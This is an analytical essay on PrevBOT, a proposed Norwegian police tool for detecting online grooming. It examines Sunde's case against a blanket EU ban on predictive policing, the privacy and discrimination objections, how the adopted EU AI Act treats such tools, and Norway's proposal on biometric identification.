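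Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, was more cautious. It studied the project with the college in a regulatory "sandbox", a scheme in which it gives guidance on a new service or product without approving it. In *The Norwegian Police University College*, Datatilsynet outlines how the college can lawfully do research on PrevBOT and considers it ethical to begin research with data from criminal cases. But it left open whether the police could use the finished tool, and pointed out that permission to do research may be worth little if they cannot. It thought using the tool could be rather intrusive for victims, offenders and random people in the chat room, depending on the design.

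The two assessments are compatible, since Sunde and Sunde were judging a concept and Datatilsynet was considering a product whose details were still undecided. Datatilsynet's caution still seems right, because even if the police may lawfully build such a tool, a particular version could interfere disproportionately with private life, depending on its error rate.

Datatilsynet also warned that the project might shift from prevention to gathering evidence and pursuing offenders. It advised the college to identify undesirable uses early and prevent them during development. The college had told the authority that prevention was the goal. Yet Sunde's 2022 article already goes beyond prevention, because she counts it as a benefit that recognising a convicted offender may lead to arrest and prosecution. The warning message may also state that the police have kept the chat. The original idea therefore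 already included part of the change Datatilsynet feared. Dropping the identification function would be the clearest way to keep the tool preventive, but it would also remove the part that might stop a repeat offender with many victims.

In a footnote to the 2022 article, Sunde concedes that PrevBOT has to process everyone's personal data in order to target individuals, yet she concludes that the police can use the tool in a targeted way "without encroaching on the fundamental rights of citizens". This conclusion is too strong. The warnings may be targeted, but the software reads every conversation, including those of the children it is supposed to protect. Europol describes this as secret surveillance. In its model case the police immediately delete data that trigger no alert, and the guide compares the processing to a fleeting observation in a public place. Immediate deletion would make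 the intrusion smaller and easier to justify, but the police would still need to justify it.

Training the tool on old case files raises a separate legal problem. Regjeringen's *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv*, a consultation paper from the Norwegian government, proposes to let the police use personal data for testing and development only if anonymous or synthetic data would make the purpose impossible or disproportionately hard to achieve. Sunde and Sunde argue that imitated chats are a poor substitute for real ones, which would help to show that PrevBOT meets that condition.

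PrevBOT was still a research project at the concept stage when Datatilsynet published its report on 20 March 2024. It is not on a 2025 list of research and development projects from Politiet, the Norwegian police, but that list covers only some of the college's projects. The list includes two doctoral projects at the college, one about grooming and one about the legal framework for preventing crime on the internet. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing PrevBOT in 2026.

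## Why she opposes a blanket ban on predictive policing

In 2022 the EU institutions disagreed about whether the police should be allowed to make predictions about individuals. The European Commission's draft AI Act classed most such predictions as high-risk, which meant the police could use them if they complied with the Act. In April 2022 the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties proposed a ban instead. They argued that such predictions violate human dignity, treat people as guilty in advance and are especially likely to discriminate. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to agree with the Commission. Europe's police chiefs warned in May that the Act could seriously affect police work.

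Sunde opposes a blanket ban because of its effect on policing online, though she does not defend predictive policing as a whole. Officers online cannot see who is present, and a ban written with street policing in mind would take away the tools that could make up for this. She thinks the police can use such tools while respecting people's rights, and concludes that the law should distinguish between uses.

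### What an officer cannot see online

Sunde uses a distinction from extension theory, which treats technology as an extension of human faculties. Some tools do what people can already do, only faster or on a larger scale. Others add an ability that people lack, such as estimating a stranger's age from a few lines of chat. An officer in a playground will notice a grown man talking to the children, but an officer in a chat room may not. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI emphasised the first kind of tool. If the police lose a tool of that kind, officers can do the work by hand, but they have no manual substitute for the second kind.

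This is a good argument about grooming, where offenders rely on false identities, but a weaker one about threats or incitement, where the text itself may show the crime. Sunde also does not weigh the advantage the police have online, where they can collect and analyse posts in vast quantities. They cannot yet do this with what people say and do in the street. This is the difficulty with the view, considered by Naarttijärvi (2019) in *Legality and Democratic Deliberation in Black Box Policing*, that officers should be as free as any citizen to read public posts.

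It is also uncertain whether the ban would have stopped PrevBOT, the chatbot Sunde uses as her example. The committees wanted to forbid two entries on the draft's high-risk list:

- Paragraph (a) covered assessing the risk that a person will offend, reoffend or become a victim.
- Paragraph (e) covered predicting crimes by profiling people, and also assessing their personality traits or past criminal behaviour.

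Sunde thinks PrevBOT might fall outside paragraph (a) and the first half of (e) because it does not itself estimate risk. The second half of (e) would probably apply, because recognising a convicted offender concerns past criminal behaviour, and an adult's willingness to pose as a child might count as a personality trait. Much of the damage she fears therefore comes from the second half of (e), and a narrower amendment might have avoided it.

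### Where would the ban have stopped?

The committees left paragraph (f) on the high-risk list. This paragraph allowed profiling "in the course of detection, investigation or prosecution" of crimes. "Investigation" and "prosecution" have definite meanings in criminal procedure, but "detection" does not. Sunde reasons that the word would add nothing if it meant only work within an open investigation, so it must include earlier intelligence work to uncover crimes that the police could investigate later. But paragraph (e) covered predictions of "actual" crimes as well as potential ones, which is nearly the same thing. If the police used profiling to look for an active drug ring, paragraph (f) would have allowed it and paragraph (e) would have forbidden it.

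She considers reserving (e) for prevention and (f) for criminal prosecution, but the police cannot commit in advance to one response. An officer who sets out to warn someone may find a crime that the police have a duty to investigate. This uncertainty matters most when the police want to use profiling to establish reasonable grounds for opening an investigation.

Sunde treats "profiling" and "assessment" as synonyms. She considers whether "assessment" might instead mean the combined work of software and officer, since profiling is automated by definition, whereas a person can make an assessment. She rejects this reading because the bar on solely automated decisions requires an officer's judgement in both cases. If the EU keeps only one term, she prefers "assessment", and she wants the provisions to be clearer that human judgement is necessary.

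These criticisms are convincing, even for someone who favours a ban. If a ban does not make clear which analyses it forbids, the police cannot obey it and citizens cannot complain of a breach. But unclear wording is a reason to rewrite a ban and does not necessarily justify dropping it.

### Cameras in the street, software in the chat room

The draft's Article 5(1)(d) restricted police use of live biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database as they pass. The restriction applied to "publicly accessible spaces", which the draft defined as physical places. Sunde found no explanation for leaving out online spaces.

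The restriction did not cover chat rooms, but the same article let states authorise some live identification only in physical places. If the committees' ban had also passed, the police might have been allowed to identify a wanted man by his face at a railway station but not a convicted offender by his writing in a chat room. Sunde therefore wants states to be able to authorise identification online too, and suggests considering the same for estimates of age and gender. She admits that borders are a problem, because the police in a state that allows the tool may act against someone living in a state that does not.

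The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, noticed the same inconsistency and drew the opposite conclusion. In a 2021 joint opinion, they called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices, keystrokes and other human features in publicly accessible spaces. Sunde quotes their view that, for consistency, the Act should also prohibit large-scale remote identification online.

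A legislature could be consistent by allowing both uses or forbidding both, so consistency alone does not show which it should choose. Sunde also argues from need. The authorities could reply that software has to analyse everyone's writing to recognise one man, which increases both the intrusion and the benefit.

### The case for stricter rules

Fair Trials, an international NGO, published a report in 2021 on automated systems in European criminal justice. In a passage that Sunde quotes, the NGO argues that these systems "reproduce and reinforce discrimination" on grounds such as race, socio-economic status and nationality. It also objects that they infringe privacy, data protection, the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. It criticises simpler automated systems as well as AI.

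Warso (2022), in *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing*, explains how the discrimination can arise. Police databases contain only the crimes that the police recorded. They may leave out much domestic violence and white-collar crime, while heavily policed groups appear often. A model trained on such data directs police attention back to those groups, and the resulting stops and arrests become new data. Researchers have no complete record of crime to compare with the databases, so they cannot easily measure how distorted they are.

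The objection based on dignity is less developed. The data protection authorities wrote that it "affects human dignity to be determined or classified by a computer" as to one's future behaviour, regardless of one's free will. Warso is sympathetic but thinks opponents can easily dismiss the argument as it stands by saying that the computer only assists an officer and that criminal justice already relies on other kinds of risk assessment. A better version is that these tools judge people by the groups they belong to and ignore their own choices. COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, reportedly uses information about whether a person's parent ever went to jail. PrevBOT is less open to this criticism when it reacts to what a man has written to a child, but it still estimates his age by comparing his writing with other people's.

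Warso mainly demands evidence that a tool works, because without it a state can hardly show that the tool is necessary, as Article 8 requires. The European Court of Human Rights has not insisted on such evidence. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the government defended keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, using statistics that the applicants disputed. The court found a violation because the measure was disproportionate, but it did not examine whether keeping the data helped to solve crimes. Warso calls this unwillingness to test claims about technology "a severe blind spot".

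Accuracy figures for a whole group can also hide poor accuracy for individuals. For these reasons, Warso would treat predictive tools as experimental and keep them out of police operations until they have been proved accurate and effective. This position is stricter than Sunde's but is not a permanent ban. Sunde would find it hard to reject, because the benefits she expects from PrevBOT depend on its working. Tests on old chats would not be enough to meet Warso's standard, because they can measure error rates but cannot show whether a warning prevents abuse. At some point researchers would need a supervised trial with real users.

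Naarttijärvi argues that clear statutes may not make police action foreseeable if the software is opaque. Suppose an American police force uses a commercial program to give people "threat scores". Someone who wants to avoid a high score cannot find out which behaviour raises it, and cannot change the score at all if it depends on ethnicity or a parent's income. The legislature may also be unable to foresee what it has authorised. The police can also adopt a technology before parliament has debated it. Swedish police, for example, had used IMSI-catchers, devices that imitate mobile phone masts to collect data from nearby phones, since at least 2005 without a legal mandate.

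Naarttijärvi proposes that the police apply to a court before introducing such a technology. Civil society groups and others could submit arguments, and the court could approve the tool, set conditions or refer the question to parliament. Courts would still review its use afterwards. Sunde's article includes no such process. She wants the statute to use clear terms and an officer to make the decision, but meeting these requirements would not reveal to the public how the software reaches its estimates.

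### What she concedes about discrimination

Sunde grants that there is evidence of unfair practices. She also accepts that profiling for intelligence purposes may reinforce discriminatory policing of marginalised groups, so the objection is not limited to crime prevention. But she offers little remedy beyond listing non-discrimination among the rights that continue to apply and relying on context and human judgement. She does not propose testing error rates for different groups, checking the training data or having outsiders audit the results. Human judgement is a weak safeguard because officers' past decisions are one source of the bias.

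Sunde notes, fairly, that most criticism of predictive policing concerns the physical world, but this does not show that online tools are less discriminatory. PrevBOT might, for example, misjudge the age of people writing in a second language if its training chats include few such writers. Researchers would have to test it to find out.

### Can PrevBOT carry the argument?

PrevBOT is an unusually favourable example of predictive policing because the crime is serious, the victims are children, the police start by looking at a risky place, and the first response may be only a warning. By contrast, according to Warso, the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List scored people's risk of involvement in gun violence from information such as their arrests and the people in their social network. A person could get a higher score because of what acquaintances had done.

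One good counterexample refutes the claim that every person-based prediction violates human rights, but it does not show that a general ban would be a mistake. Legislatures sometimes ban a whole category because they cannot reliably tell harmless uses from harmful ones, and they can add an exception for a case like PrevBOT. Sunde's evidence supports such an exception at least as well as it supports keeping the whole category legal.

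Her argument also relies on PrevBOT, which nobody had built when she wrote. Her claim that the police can use it without violating rights was therefore a prediction about a design. Her argument still establishes that the committees had given too little thought to online policing. But to show that high-risk rules are generally better than a ban, she would have needed to examine some of the tools critics had in mind.

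### What the EU adopted

The EU chose a narrower ban than the committees had proposed. The ban is in Article 5(1)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024). The draft had used that number for the rules on live identification, which are now in Article 5(1)(h). The ban forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

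| Sunde's concern in 2022 | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| A blanket ban is too broad | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality are forbidden |
| The text should make human judgement clearer | The exception covers support for a human assessment |
| "Profiling" and "assessment" overlap | Both terms remain |
| "Detection" is undefined | It remains undefined, and profiling during detection is high-risk |
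| Predictions about victims could have their own paragraph | They have one on the high-risk list |
| Live identification rules leave out online spaces | They still cover only physical places |

The result is close to what she wanted on her main point, though much of the wording she criticised survives. The ban's scope now depends heavily on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require any additional element in the assessment to be real and meaningful, so the police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact. The guidelines leave place-based prediction outside the ban in principle, unless the police turn a neighbourhood's score into a score for someone who lives there. They are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

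PrevBOT is a borderline case under the adopted text. The exception does not fit it well, because the software flags a man before an officer has assessed any facts. The police could argue instead that the alert is not based solely on profiling, since it also depends on what he wrote to a child. But software analyses those messages too, so Sunde's broad reading of "profiling" might bring PrevBOT under the ban. The Act's preamble supports the police's argument, because under it people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The police would run the least legal risk if an officer first established that a man had approached children sexually and only then used the software to estimate his age.

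Tools that fall outside the ban will usually be high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the police uses on the high-risk list. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Until the duties apply, a tool just outside the ban is subject mainly to data protection and human rights law.

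### Norway's proposal on later identification

Norway has begun to draft its own rules on biometric identification after the event, for example when the police search recorded video for a suspect's face. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, already runs facial recognition at the request of police districts. On 21 November 2025 the Ministry of Justice proposed a new section 7 a in the Police Databases Act to authorise such identification with AI. The police would need a prosecutor's approval, normally in advance, and would have to document each use.

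KK-utvalget (2026), the committee that oversees police wiretapping and similar surveillance, criticized the proposal. The committee welcomed statutory rules but preferred approval by a court, because prosecutors have an interest in the case. It also wanted only specially qualified staff to use the systems.

Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2026), Norway's equality ombud, also asked for court approval, and directly addressed discrimination, which Sunde treats very briefly. It warned that facial recognition is still less accurate for ethnic minorities, women and some people with disabilities. It wanted the police to report error rates and which groups the software misidentifies most often. It also wanted them to report which types of crime they use it for, because concentrating on certain crimes could expose immigrants to more searches even if the software were equally accurate for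 everyone. Outsiders could use these figures to check whether the safeguards were working.

The ministry wanted the law to allow for new technology, so it did not limit the proposal to faces. KK-utvalget would limit it to facial images so that citizens and officials know what the law permits. If a linguistic fingerprint counts as biometric data, as Sunde argues, the broader version might let the police use a tool like PrevBOT to compare saved chats with the writing of convicted offenders. The European Commission's guidelines cast some doubt on that classification, because a passage on emotion recognition treats the way a person types as biometric data but not the content or tone of a written text. If the statute named the permitted techniques, the police and the courts would not have to settle whether a linguistic fingerprint is biometric data.
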